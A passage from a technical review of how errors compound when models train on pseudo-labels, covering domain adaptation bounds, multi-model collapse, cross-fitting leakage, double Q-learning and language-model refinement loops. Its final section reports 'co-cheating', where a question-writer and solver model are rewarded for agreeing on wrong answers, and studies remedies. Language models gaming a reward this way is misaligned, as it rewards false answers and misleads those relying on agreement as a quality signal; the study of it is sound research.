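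Regularisation, which limits the size of a model's coefficients, is essential here. Without it, training a model on its own pseudo-labels need not change the model if it already agrees with all of them. When Kumar and colleagues removed regularisation, accuracy on the portraits dropped from 84% back to 77%, and more unlabelled data did not close the gap.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) and replaces the exponential bound with a linear one. Under the linear bound, each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it. After *T* steps, with *n* unlabelled examples in each and an average shift of Δ per step, the error is at most the starting error plus terms of order TΔ, T/√n and 1/√(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

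The two bounds are compatible. Kumar and colleagues' bound can stay at zero no matter how far the data move in total, but it magnifies any existing error. The linear bound doesn't magnify earlier errors, but it grows with the total distance moved and becomes uninformative when that distance is large. It also doesn't show that self-training helps, because the original model, without retraining, has an error of at most the starting error plus a term of order TΔ, by a lemma in the same paper.

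Whether errors compound therefore depends on the factor by which each step multiplies the old error. If the factor is above 1, the error can grow exponentially. At 1, the error grows by a fixed amount per step, as when generated data replace real data. Below 1, it levels off, as in the one-round recursion for systematic error. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) derives a similar limit on how far a real loop strays from the point where an ideal version would settle, but that point may be wrong.

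### What carries over to two models

Some of these results apply directly to a two-model loop. Suppose *A* labels new inputs for *B*, *B* labels new inputs for *A*, and each model trains from scratch on those labels alone. The sequence A₀, B₁, A₁, B₂ is then a single chain of models, and each round consists of two refits. With the numbers in the worked example, the risk is lowest after one round, at 0.62, and rises to 0.91 after two and 1.51 after three. Wu, Yang and Sun's general theorem allows the number of examples, the penalty on large coefficients and the spread of the inputs to change between refits, so *A* and *B* can differ in these ways.

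Co-training's advantage comes from the two models using different features, which this theory doesn't allow. In the theory, *B* gets all its information from *A*, so a second model works no better than a second copy of the first.

Wu, Zhou and Su (*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, 2026) come closest to a theory of many rounds with several models. They generalise the shared-pool setting of Vu and colleagues to any pattern of who learns from whom. They draw each model as a point, with an arrow to every model that trains on its output. Sources of real data and models that have stopped training are points that no arrow enters, and both count as stable. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit.

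For linear regression, they prove that two rules decide the outcome:

- A model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, or if it learns, directly or indirectly, from a model in that position.
- Every other model that keeps training avoids collapse, provided that the models would be about equally accurate if all of them trained on real data.

Two models that train only on each other therefore both collapse, even if both started with real data. Giving one of them real data in every round is enough to prevent both from collapsing. For example, suppose a model trained on one batch of real data has error *v*. If *A* trains on a new real batch and an equally large batch from *B*, while *B* trains only on one batch from *A*, the errors settle at about *v* for *A* and 2*v* for *B*.

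However, real data do not protect a model that also trains on an unstable model's output. In one of Wu, Zhou and Su's examples, three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if most of the fourth model's data are real. The fourth model's error keeps growing because the error in the output it trains on keeps growing, and no fixed share of real data can offset that.

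The real data contain no systematic errors, as in the theory of Vu and colleagues. Every batch of generated labels contains new random noise, and the models use every label they receive. Wu, Zhou and Su extend the result to a broad class of other statistical models, but only for very large samples, and again without selecting labels.

These results are hard to transfer to co-training or co-teaching because each model selects only its most confident labels to pass on. The errors in those labels depend on the model's own mistakes and on the other model's mistakes from the previous round, so they are no longer random noise around the model's prediction. None of these theorems bounds how often the two models come to share an error or identifies the round in which they should stop.

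## How do held-out predictions and resampling limit leakage?

A held-out prediction comes from a model that never trained on that example, so the example's label can't directly influence the prediction. This works well for one pass through the data, but in a loop the label can influence later predictions indirectly, through the pseudo-labels that the other model trains on.

### How much of a label error comes back

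Least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising the sum of squared errors, shows the size of the leak exactly. Suppose the model has *p* coefficients and *n* training examples. If *X* holds the inputs, with one row per example, and *y* holds the labels, the model's predictions for its own training examples are

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Each prediction is a weighted sum of all the labels. The weight of example *i*'s own label in its prediction is h_i, the *i*-th diagonal entry of *H*, which statisticians call the example's leverage. If that label is 10 units too high, the prediction rises by 10·h_i.

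The leverages add up to *p*, so they average p/n. With 50 coefficients and 100 examples, an error in a label shifts the model's prediction for that example by half the error on average. Suppose the true value is 20 and the recorded label is 30. A model that would otherwise have predicted 20 now predicts about 25, and the label looks wrong by 5 instead of 10. A model with at least as many coefficients as examples can usually fit every label exactly, in which case comparing the labels with the predictions can't reveal any errors.

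In least squares, dividing the gap between label and prediction by 1 − h_i gives the exact gap for a model trained without that example. In this example, the corrected gap is 5/0.5 = 10. The stopping rule of Wu, Yang and Sun uses the same correction. Large networks have no such exact formula, so the usual solution is to train extra models on parts of the data.

### Cross-fitting and double machine learning

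Cross-fitting with *K* folds has four steps:

1. Divide the examples at random into *K* folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, train a model on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Use that model to predict the fold it didn't train on.
4. Combine the folds, so that every example has one held-out prediction.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, use cross-fitting to estimate a single quantity when many other factors are involved. An example would be the effect of a training course on earnings. One model predicts each person's earnings from background data such as age and education, and another predicts from the same data whether the person took the course. Let u_i be the part of person *i*'s earnings that the first model fails to predict, and v_i the part of their participation that the second fails to predict.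 One version of the estimated effect is

Σ(v_i · u_i) / Σ(v_i²)

Even a small leak can bias this estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a model whose predictions for its own training examples move a share 1/N^(1/2 − ε) of the way towards the labels, where *N* is the number of examples and ε is a small positive number. With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the share is only 2.5%. The share shrinks as *N* grows, but the bias it causes grows relative to the estimate's random error, in proportion to N^ε. This happens because the leaks all push the estimate in the same direction, so they don't cancel across examples as random errors largely do. In their simulation, two-fold cross-fitting removed this bias.

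Their main theorem guarantees that, for large *N*, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is approximately normally distributed around zero, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid. Besides some technical conditions, it requires the following:

- The examples are independent draws from one population.
- The prediction models' errors shrink fast enough, roughly faster than N^(−1/4).
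- The formula for the estimate is Neyman-orthogonal, which means that small prediction errors have almost no effect on it.

The formula above is orthogonal because the remaining bias depends on products of the two models' errors, so if each model has an error of 10%, the bias is about 1%.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) separates the effects of orthogonality and cross-fitting using 10,000 simulated datasets. The last column shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

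| Formula | Orthogonal | Cross-fitting | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Combined | Yes | Yes | 47 | 94.5% |
| Combined | Yes | No | 142 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | No | Yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | No | No | 644 | 81.5% |
| Inverse probability weighting | No | Yes | 756 | 85.1% |
| Inverse probability weighting | No | No | 747 | 85.3% |

Cross-fitting cut the bias by two thirds with the orthogonal formula but made little difference with the others. Two-model loops train directly on predictions and have no orthogonal formula to cancel the errors in them, so cross-fitting alone may help them little. It keeps an example's own label out of its prediction, but the prediction's other errors still enter training in full.

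Each model also trains on less data. For least squares with normally distributed inputs, the average squared prediction error is σ²p/(n − p − 1), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The table applies this formula to n = 200 examples and p = 50 coefficients.

| Folds | Examples per model | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| No split | 200 | 0.34σ² |
| 10 | 180 | 0.39σ² |
| 5 | 160 | 0.46σ² |
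| 2 | 100 | 1.02σ² |

Splitting the data into two folds triples the error in this example, while using ten folds raises it by only about 15%. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in a variety of examples. *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels* (2021) likewise recommends more folds, because each model then has more training data and predicts more accurately. However, more folds require more computation, since each pass requires *K* models.

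### How a loop brings the leak back

The guarantee for cross-fitting covers one pass over independent data, but a loop that replaces labels can undo the separation between the folds in a single step.

Take two folds of 100 examples each and a linear model with 50 coefficients. Model 1 trains on the given labels of fold 1 and arrives at the coefficients b₁. The loop then replaces every label in fold 2 with model 1's prediction, X₂b₁, and model 2 trains on the result:

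b₂ = (X₂ᵀX₂)⁻¹X₂ᵀ(X₂b₁) = b₁

Model 2 is an exact copy of model 1, so its predictions on fold 1 are the same as model 1's predictions for its own training data. On average, they still contain half of any label error in fold 1, even though model 2 never trained on that fold and its predictions there would normally count as held out. Adding more examples to fold 2 would not change this, because their labels would also come from model 1.

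If fold 2 had only 25 examples, model 2 could recover only part of b₁. If the inputs also vary equally in every direction and model 2 uses the smallest coefficients that fit, then on average a quarter of the label error would come back instead of half. But model 2 would also lose half of the signal, as in the repeated refits of the previous section.

Keeping some weight on the given labels reduces the leak without this loss. *CrossSplit* (2022) trains two networks on separate halves of a noisy dataset. Each network's training labels are a weighted mixture of the given labels and the other network's predictions. *CrossSplit* argues that the other network can't memorise a label it never sees in training. This rules out direct memorisation, but information about the label can still reach that network indirectly, because each network trains on labels that contain the other's predictions.

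In the least-squares example, an equal mixture makes model 2 the average of model 1 and a model trained on fold 2's given labels. A quarter of the error then comes back. If both models keep retraining on fresh mixtures like this, the share that comes back settles at a sixth. Fold 2's given labels reduce the leak for as long as they stay in use, because they contain information that didn't pass through model 1.

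Redrawing the folds also weakens the protection from held-out predictions. Suppose the model trained on each half of the 200 examples labels the other half, and the loop then divides the examples into two new random halves. Each new half contains about equal numbers of labels from the two models. If the inputs again vary equally in every direction, about a third of an error in an original label returns in the next held-out prediction for that example, compared with a quarter for a single model trained on all 200 original labels. By the second round, splitting the data can therefore leak more than not splitting it.

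Complete separation requires a new set of examples at every step. With 200 examples and four training steps, each model would get only 50 examples, the same as its number of coefficients, so it would fit every label exactly.

### What each kind of resampling adds

Theorists often assume sample splitting, where every step of a repeated procedure uses a fresh, independent batch. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, instead analyse two successive fits on the same dataset, where the second fit's loss depends on the first model's predictions. Their theory covers linear models with many examples and many features.

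In the theory of a single fit, a model's output on a training example depends on the example's label and on a normally distributed held-out prediction. Cui and Lu show that reusing the data for the second fit adds a correction to this held-out prediction that would be absent with a fresh batch. The correction is proportional to the slope of the first loss at that example, which is roughly how strongly the example's label influenced the first model.

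Reusing data can still be worthwhile. Cui and Lu apply their theory to active learning, in which a first model helps choose which further examples people should label. In one case, where people could label 70% of the examples, leaving the first model's training data out of the final fit could reduce accuracy considerably. But those labels were all correct, whereas reusing data in a loop with pseudo-labels also means training on incorrect labels again.

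**Bootstrap teachers.** The bootstrap draws a new training set of *n* examples from the original *n*, with replacement, so each model misses about 37% of the examples. Averaging the predictions of several such models reduces their random error. Suppose *K* models each have random error with variance *v*, any two of these errors have correlation ρ, and all the models share a systematic error *b*. The expected squared error of their average is

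b² + v·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With ρ = 0.5, averaging three models reduces the random part from *v* to 0.67*v*, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5*v*. The systematic part stays at b². Averaging alone also doesn't stop leakage. The average used to check a label must include only models that weren't trained on that example.

Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models*, tested a similar scheme on STL-10, a photo dataset with ten classes and 5,000 labelled training images. They trained three networks of different designs, each on a random 4,000 of the labelled images. They then used the networks' averaged predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images, adding the 10,000 most confident in each round. The table shows test accuracy by the number of pseudo-labels.

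| Method | None | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One network (ResNet-18) | 72.2% | 72.5% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Three networks, all the data | 70.5% | 76.5% | 76.9% | 77.4% |
| Three networks, random subsets | 70.5% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 78.9% |

Most of the improvement over the single network comes from averaging three designs, and the random subsets add about 1.5 points. At first, training on fewer labels lowered the individual networks' accuracy by between 1.5 and 4.1 points. After the last round, all three were about one point better than their counterparts trained on all the data. (The identical starting figures for the two groups are odd, because the networks in them had different accuracies.)

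A large network can memorise one wrong label with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. If the network then labels new examples, it passes on mainly the mistakes it has generalised. The linear model in the example above has only 50 coefficients, so fitting one wrong label changes its predictions everywhere, and the leak persists even with new inputs. Splitting data may therefore work better for large networks than the least-squares example suggests.

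**Restarting from random weights.** A network that continues training from its old weights can retain memorised labels even after the loop has replaced them in the dataset. Restarting erases what the network memorised but doesn't correct errors in the labels, as the heart-scan experiments of Liu and colleagues showed. It has no effect in ordinary least squares, because the best fit doesn't depend on the starting point.

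### Errors that every fold shares

A random split spreads a systematic error across all the folds. Models trained on different folds then learn the same false pattern, so their held-out predictions agree with the error.

In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) worked out how much this matters for a method they call noisy cross-validation. A network trains on one half of a noisy dataset and predicts the labels of the other half. The method keeps the examples whose given label matches the prediction, then swaps the halves and repeats the process with a new network.

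Their theory assumes a large network that has fully fitted the noisy labels. Such a network reproduces the noise on new images. If 40% of the dogs in its training data have the label "cat", it also classifies about 40% of new dogs as cats. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels and *c* the number of classes. Among the examples that the method keeps, the share with correct labels is

(1 − e)² / [(1 − e)² + e²/(c − 1)] for symmetric noise

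(1 − e)² / [(1 − e)² + e²] for pair noise

In each denominator, (1 − e)² is the probability that the label and the prediction are both correct, and the other term is the probability that they are wrong in the same way. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, 95% of the kept labels are correct under symmetric noise but only 69% under pair noise. The split prevents leakage equally well in both cases. The percentages differ because networks trained on separate halves rarely repeat each other's symmetric errors but often repeat systematic ones.

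Selection increases the share of wrong labels among examples of a kind that the network can recognise if most of them are mislabelled. Suppose annotators wrongly marked 90% of the conference tutorials with handouts as course pages, and a network can recognise such tutorials. By the same formula, only about 1% of the tutorials the method keeps would have the right label, compared with 10% before selection.

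The method also discards many correct labels, keeping only a share 1 − e of them, so Chen and colleagues repeat it. In each round they start a new network, redraw the halves among the examples not yet accepted, and train on the accepted examples plus one half. They also remove some examples with very high loss. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, four rounds recovered about 90% of the correctly labelled images, and about 10% of the accepted labels were wrong. For a single pass, the formulas predict the same 10% error rate but recovery of only 50% of the correctly labelled images.

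Chen and colleagues also used a smaller network with shorter training in this experiment, which limited memorisation and improved the selection. The share of correct labels among the accepted examples fell slightly over the rounds. The method doesn't recheck accepted examples, so any wrong labels among them remain.

Finally, they trained two networks by co-teaching, starting with only the accepted examples. The table compares the results with those of ordinary co-teaching on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

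| Wrong labels | Ordinary co-teaching | With noisy cross-validation first |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20%, symmetric | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| 50%, symmetric | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| 80%, symmetric | 16.2% | 52.3% |
| 40%, pair | 84.6% | 86.0% |

The benefit is by far largest with 80% symmetric noise, where ordinary co-teaching fails almost completely. On web photographs with naturally occurring label errors, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 65.2% on one validation set and from 61.5% to 61.6% on another.

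### Two networks that relabel the data

*Iterative Cross Learning on Noisy Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) rewrites the labels, whereas selection leaves them unchanged. The method splits a noisy dataset in half, trains a separate network on each half, and uses both networks to predict every label in the full dataset. If the two predictions for an example agree, that prediction becomes its new label; otherwise, the method assigns a random class. Two new networks are then trained on the revised labels.

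Each network therefore labels both its own training half and the other half. A memorised wrong label survives the first relabelling only if the network trained on the other half predicts the same class or a random draw restores it. The random labels replace some correct predictions, and with ten classes only one draw in ten is right. Yuan and colleagues accept this because the next networks learn more easily from labels with random errors than from labels with patterned ones.

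The table shows test error after one relabelling, with no clean data to guide training. The noise level is the share of labels that Yuan and colleagues replaced with a random class, so about a tenth of the replaced labels are still correct.

| Data | Noise level | Ordinary training | Iterative Cross Learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 30% | 2.29% | 2.00% |
| MNIST | 50% | 3.76% | 2.54% |
| MNIST | 70% | 6.60% | 3.58% |
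| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 30.6% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40.4% | 33.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with 30% noise, about 27% of the labels were initially wrong. Networks with an error rate near 25% can't improve much on those labels, and further rounds of relabelling made the results worse in a version that used clean data for monitoring. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method needs a network whose error rate after training on clean data is below the noise level. They stop after one relabelling when they have no clean examples to show whether another would help.

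These results don't show how much the split itself contributes, because no experiment tested the same relabelling without separate halves. The experiments also used only uniform noise, which two networks are unlikely to reproduce in the same way. Yuan and colleagues found that keeping the same two halves throughout worked slightly better than redrawing them, although redrawing reduces the leak in the least-squares example. They suggest that a single split may happen to make one half easier to learn from, and the method can keep the better network at the end.

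*Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test. The task is to locate body parts, such as the right shoulder, in photographs. The unlabelled photographs are divided into two fixed halves, and each round trains a new network from random weights. In odd-numbered rounds, the network trains on the first half and the photographs with true labels, then labels the second half. In even-numbered rounds, the halves switch roles.

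On photographs of people playing sports, with true labels for 5% of them, the full method located 70.8% of the body parts correctly. Without the alternating halves, it located 67.1% and improved little or not at all after the first round. The 3.7-point difference is more than twice the standard deviation across three runs of the full method, which was 1.5 points.

This alternation has the same structure as the two-fold loop in which model 2 became a copy of model 1. It probably succeeds because every round of training includes true labels and the networks are large enough for some memorised errors to stay confined to individual photographs. Iterative label refinement and CrossFit apply similar splits to language models.

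### Two estimators that evaluate each other's choices

A related problem arises when a program uses reinforcement learning to choose its actions. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action as the total reward that should follow, with later rewards counting for less. After taking an action and receiving a reward *r*, it moves its estimate for that action towards

r + γ · (highest estimated value among the next actions)

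Q-learning uses the same estimates of action values to choose the best action and to evaluate it. These estimates contain random errors, and the highest one is likely to be high partly by luck, so Q-learning counts the lucky error as real value. The overestimate then spreads to the actions that led to that state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) cites an early result that if the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε and there are *m* actions, each target can be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, that is 0.81ε.

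Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. To update the first set, it picks the next action using the first set and takes that action's value from the second. The next update may swap the roles. Each experience trains only one set, so the errors that affect which action is picked are largely separate from the errors in that action's value.

Double Q-learning can underestimate the value of the best action because it uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and errors in the first set lead it to choose the worse one 20% of the time. Even if the second set is right on average, the estimated value of the best action will average 0.8 instead of 1. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) describes a method that tries to balance overestimation and underestimation. *On the Estimation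 Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that when the estimates are imprecise, double Q-learning can also have several approximate resting points, so the two sets may settle on values that are consistent with each other but wrong.

In a simplified game of roulette, the best choice is not to bet, which has a true value of 0. *Two-Step Q-Learning* (2024) reports that after 100,000 episodes, with one choice of learning rate, Q-learning estimated the best value as 4.41 and double Q-learning estimated it as −4.85. In this case, double Q-learning's second estimator reversed the direction of the error without reducing it.

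In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) used 57 Atari video games to study how far to separate two estimators when both are neural networks. The usual method, Double DQN, trains one network and uses an older copy of it as the evaluator. The copy shares many of the network's errors, and the method overestimated values in all but one game. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two sets of estimates on each other's evaluations, with most of the network's layers shared. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved performance in 47, and raised the overall score by 31%.

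Using two fully separate networks reduced overestimation much further, often to the point of underestimation, but the gain in overall score fell to 23%. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried giving each set of estimates its own store of past experience, so that no experience trained both. In tests on 11 games, this made the estimates more accurate when the two sets shared layers, but slightly lowered the scores. With fully separate networks, it lowered the scores substantially, possibly because each network had to generalise from only half of the experience.

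## Does splitting the data work inside a language-model loop?

Splitting the data can work, but the two main studies differ in how well they isolate its effect. In iterative label refinement, two models each relabel the other's half of the data, and performance improves only if a separate judge approves the changes. In CrossFit, a question-writing model gets its feedback from a solver that never trained on the same source documents. In CrossFit's controlled comparisons, the split itself accounted for a large drop in false agreement.

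### Iterative label refinement

Developers usually adapt a language model to its tasks in two stages. They first train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then on comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when both the examples and the comparisons contain many mistakes.

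The usual way to use comparisons is preference optimisation, which adjusts the model so that it gives the preferred answers more often. Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to correct the training answers instead. Each round has six steps:

1. Split the training examples into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each copy write new answers for the half it didn't train on.
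4. Ask a judge to choose between each new answer and the current one.
5. Adopt the new answers that the judge prefers, up to 15% of the dataset. If there are more, take those about which the judge is most confident.
6. Fine-tune a new model on the whole revised dataset, starting again from the base model.

The method relies on a fine-tuned model often being more accurate than the answers it trained on, which Lang and colleagues also found. But leakage weakens this advantage on the questions the model trained on, so each copy answers only the half it didn't train on.

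Ye and colleagues used tasks with known answers so they could measure accuracy, and they simulated unreliable people with small language models. They fine-tuned one small model on true answers for half of each training set, then used it to write flawed answers for the other half. The judge was another copy of the same small model, trained to tell true answers from weaker ones that the first copy had produced earlier in its training. The judge made mistakes, but its judgments added some information from true answers that the larger model never saw.

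The experiments covered four settings. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Task | Model that wrote the flawed answers | Model in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| Database queries (BIRD) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| Following instructions and refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

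Ye and colleagues compared refinement with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method. Over six rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did in all four settings, and DPO either helped little or made the model worse. The gains from refinement were modest. On GSM8K with the 70B model, all scores were between about 66% and 72%.

The next table gives the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K for the first four rounds. In the middle row, two models trained on separate halves of the data produced the answers that DPO compared.

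| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with split data | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

By the third round, refinement was almost four points ahead of DPO, but it then slipped slightly. Three DPO variants with loss functions meant to tolerate noisy comparisons did little better than standard DPO, ending between 33.9% and 35.3%.

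DPO includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. When the judge was always right, a small penalty worked best and DPO improved the model. When the judge was unreliable, a small penalty let the model fit the judge's mistakes, while a large one kept it close to a starting model that had already learned the flawed answers. Refinement avoids this trade-off because it trains a new model each time, and that model can differ a lot from the previous one.

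### What the judge and the split contribute

In the most informative control, Ye and colleagues removed the judge and added 15% of the new answers to the dataset each round without any comparison. The two models still trained on separate halves of the data and answered only questions they hadn't seen. Performance fell in all four settings, so held-out predictions alone were not enough to prevent a decline.

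A simple calculation shows what a weak judge adds. Let *u* be the share of examples where the current answer is wrong and the new one is right, and *v* the share where the reverse is true. If the judge picks the right answer with probability *j*, and the loop adopts every answer the judge prefers, the accuracy of the dataset changes by

u·j − v·(1 − j)

Without a judge, accuracy changes by *u* − *v*. Suppose *u* is 10% and *v* is 12%. Replacing every old answer then lowers accuracy by 2 points, but using a judge that is right 60% of the time raises it by 1.2 points. The judge raises accuracy only if it is right more than *v*/(*u* + *v*) of the time, which is 54.5% in this example. Ye and colleagues give the threshold as one half, which is exact only when the new answers are as accurate as the old ones.

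They suggest that the version without a judge failed because of model collapse. Another possibility is that *v* was larger than *u*. Each copy trained on only half the examples, so its answers may have been less accurate than those of a model trained on all of them.

The experiments don't show how much the split contributed, because none of them kept the judge and removed the split. The split made almost no difference to DPO, but DPO never puts the new answers into the fine-tuning data, so this result is weak evidence about refinement. The test on photographs of athletes is more direct evidence for splitting, though it involved a different kind of task. Removing the alternating halves in that test lowered the score by 3.7 points.

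The limit of 15% also matters. On GSM8K, a limit of 5% corrected the answers too slowly, and limits of 20% and 30% gave less stable results. A low limit also keeps many original answers in the dataset. At least 40% remain after four rounds, and these don't depend on anything the two models learned from each other. In the previous section's least-squares example, keeping some weight on the given labels reduced leakage in the same way.

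A loop can sometimes correct labels without a separate judge if it is more selective about which labels it replaces. The method in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) has a model attempt each problem several times. It replaces the given label with the most common answer only if that answer has become more frequent during training and has stayed consistent over time. When it replaces a label, the chance of choosing a wrong answer shrinks exponentially with K·Δ², where *K* is the number of attempts and Δ is how much more probable the correct answer is than its competitors. The guarantee therefore holds only if the model already favours the correct answer, which it doesn't when it makes systematic errors on that kind of problem.

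Theory also suggests that relabelling in general has a limit. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a related procedure, in which a strong model sees some weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels. The procedure can't remove all of the error, so it falls short of the best possible method.

### Refinement with human answers and judgements

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with online workers in place of the small models. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions, with one to two minutes for each. They also made 1,000 comparisons for every round of each method, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each. The model was Llama 3 70B, and each of the two rounds of refinement could change at most 10% of the answers.

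Refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a small penalty, and improved slowly with a large one. The workers' comparisons for DPO all came from models trained with one penalty setting. Runs with other settings reused those comparisons, which may have put those runs at a disadvantage.

In one case, the instruction was to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method. The worker described a forest missing from maps, while another model-written answer gave the correct meaning. The human judge chose the correct answer, and it replaced the worker's answer in the training data.

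Judging such pairs is fairly easy, and the results most resembled the simulations in which the example answers were flawed but the judge was reliable. The results are weaker evidence about tasks where people can't recognise the better answer. The workers preferred the new answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions in both rounds, but they chose new answers less often in the second, so the benefit may shrink as the loop continues.

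### When a question-writer and a solver share errors

CrossFit splits the data in a loop in which a language model writes the questions. It modifies the system from *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which was developed for language models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. One model, the question-writer, starts from a source document and produces a question and an answer, which serves as the pseudo-label. A second model, the solver, searches for the answer and earns a reward if its response matches the pseudo-label.

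The question-writer's reward depends on how many of the solver's five attempts match the pseudo-label. If *k* of them match, the reward is

(5 − k)/4 for k from 1 to 4, and 0 for k = 0 or k = 5

There is also a small reward for correct formatting. The rule favours questions that are hard but solvable, and the reward is highest when exactly one attempt matches the pseudo-label. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the pseudo-label is correct. A question with a wrong label that the solver repeats once in five attempts gets the full reward of 1, while a question with a correct label that the solver matches four times out of five gets 0.25.

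Suppose a document names the engineer who designed a bridge and the contractor who built it. The question-writer generates a question about who designed the bridge but gives the contractor's name as the answer. The solver trains on this pair. When the question-writer later makes the same mistake in another question from that document, the solver is more likely to repeat the contractor's name, and their agreement earns a reward.

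Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, call this pattern co-cheating, though they don't mean that the models coordinate intentionally. They ran the loop with two models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, for three rounds, each with 18 training steps for the question-writer and 25 for the solver. At every step, they saved the source document, the pseudo-label and the five solver responses.

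After training, GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, used each source document to construct a reference answer and checked the saved answers against it. It left a case unresolved when the evidence was insufficient, which happened in about 14% of cases. These checks never influenced the training. They gave five measures:

- **Label accuracy** is the share of pseudo-labels that are correct.
- **Solver accuracy** is the share of solver responses that are correct.
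- **Agreement** is the share of solver responses that match the pseudo-label, which is all the loop itself can observe.
- **False agreement** is the share of responses that match the pseudo-label when both are wrong.
- **Lost credit** is the share of responses that are correct but earn nothing because the pseudo-label is wrong.

Agreement consists of correct matches plus false agreement, and solver accuracy consists of correct matches plus lost credit. Therefore

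agreement − solver accuracy = false agreement − lost credit

In the third round with the 4B model, agreement was 71.0% and solver accuracy was 66.9%. The 4.1-point gap is the false agreement (6.1%) minus the lost credit (2.0%). If these two rates are equal, agreement equals solver accuracy, even if the loop rewards many wrong answers and rejects just as many right ones.

In the first round, false agreement was 0.4% with the 4B model and 0.3% with the 9B model, and wrong labels led more often to lost credit. By the third round, false agreement had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, while lost credit had fallen. Harder questions alone wouldn't make the two models agree more often on the same wrong answer, though they could explain a fall in accuracy.

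### Checking the labels or splitting the feedback

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, multi-sample verification, checks each question before it enters training. The same model used in the loop answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it. A question passes only if at least two answers in each group agree and the two majority answers match. The majority answer then replaces the question-writer's label.

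This check filters out unstable answers, but the same model gives all six. If the model consistently confuses the designer of a bridge with the contractor, the wrong answer can win both votes.

CrossFit changes which solvers evaluate the question-writer but does not change the labels. It permanently assigns each source document to one of two folds and puts each question in the same fold as its document. It also trains two additional solvers, one on each fold. When the question-writer produces a question, the solver trained on the other fold attempts it. The question-writer's reward is based on that solver's matches with the pseudo-label, under the same rule as before.

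The main solver still trains on the accepted questions from both folds, so it doesn't lose half of its data. The additional solvers affect it only indirectly, through the questions and labels that the question-writer learns to produce. The additional solvers have nothing to train on until the first round ends, so CrossFit makes no difference until the second round.

The table gives the measures for the third round, as averages over its 43 steps. "Coupled loop" means the unmodified system.

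| Model and method | Label accuracy | Solver accuracy | Agreement | False agreement | Lost credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4B, coupled loop | 74.7% | 66.9% | 71.0% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 4B, multi-sample verification | 74.7% | 70.8% | 74.5% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| 4B, CrossFit | 81.9% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 4B, both | 84.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 9B, coupled loop | 73.7% | 68.9% | 75.2% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
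| 9B, multi-sample verification | 77.0% | 72.7% | 78.8% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| 9B, CrossFit | 85.1% | 71.2% | 70.9% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 9B, both | 87.8% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

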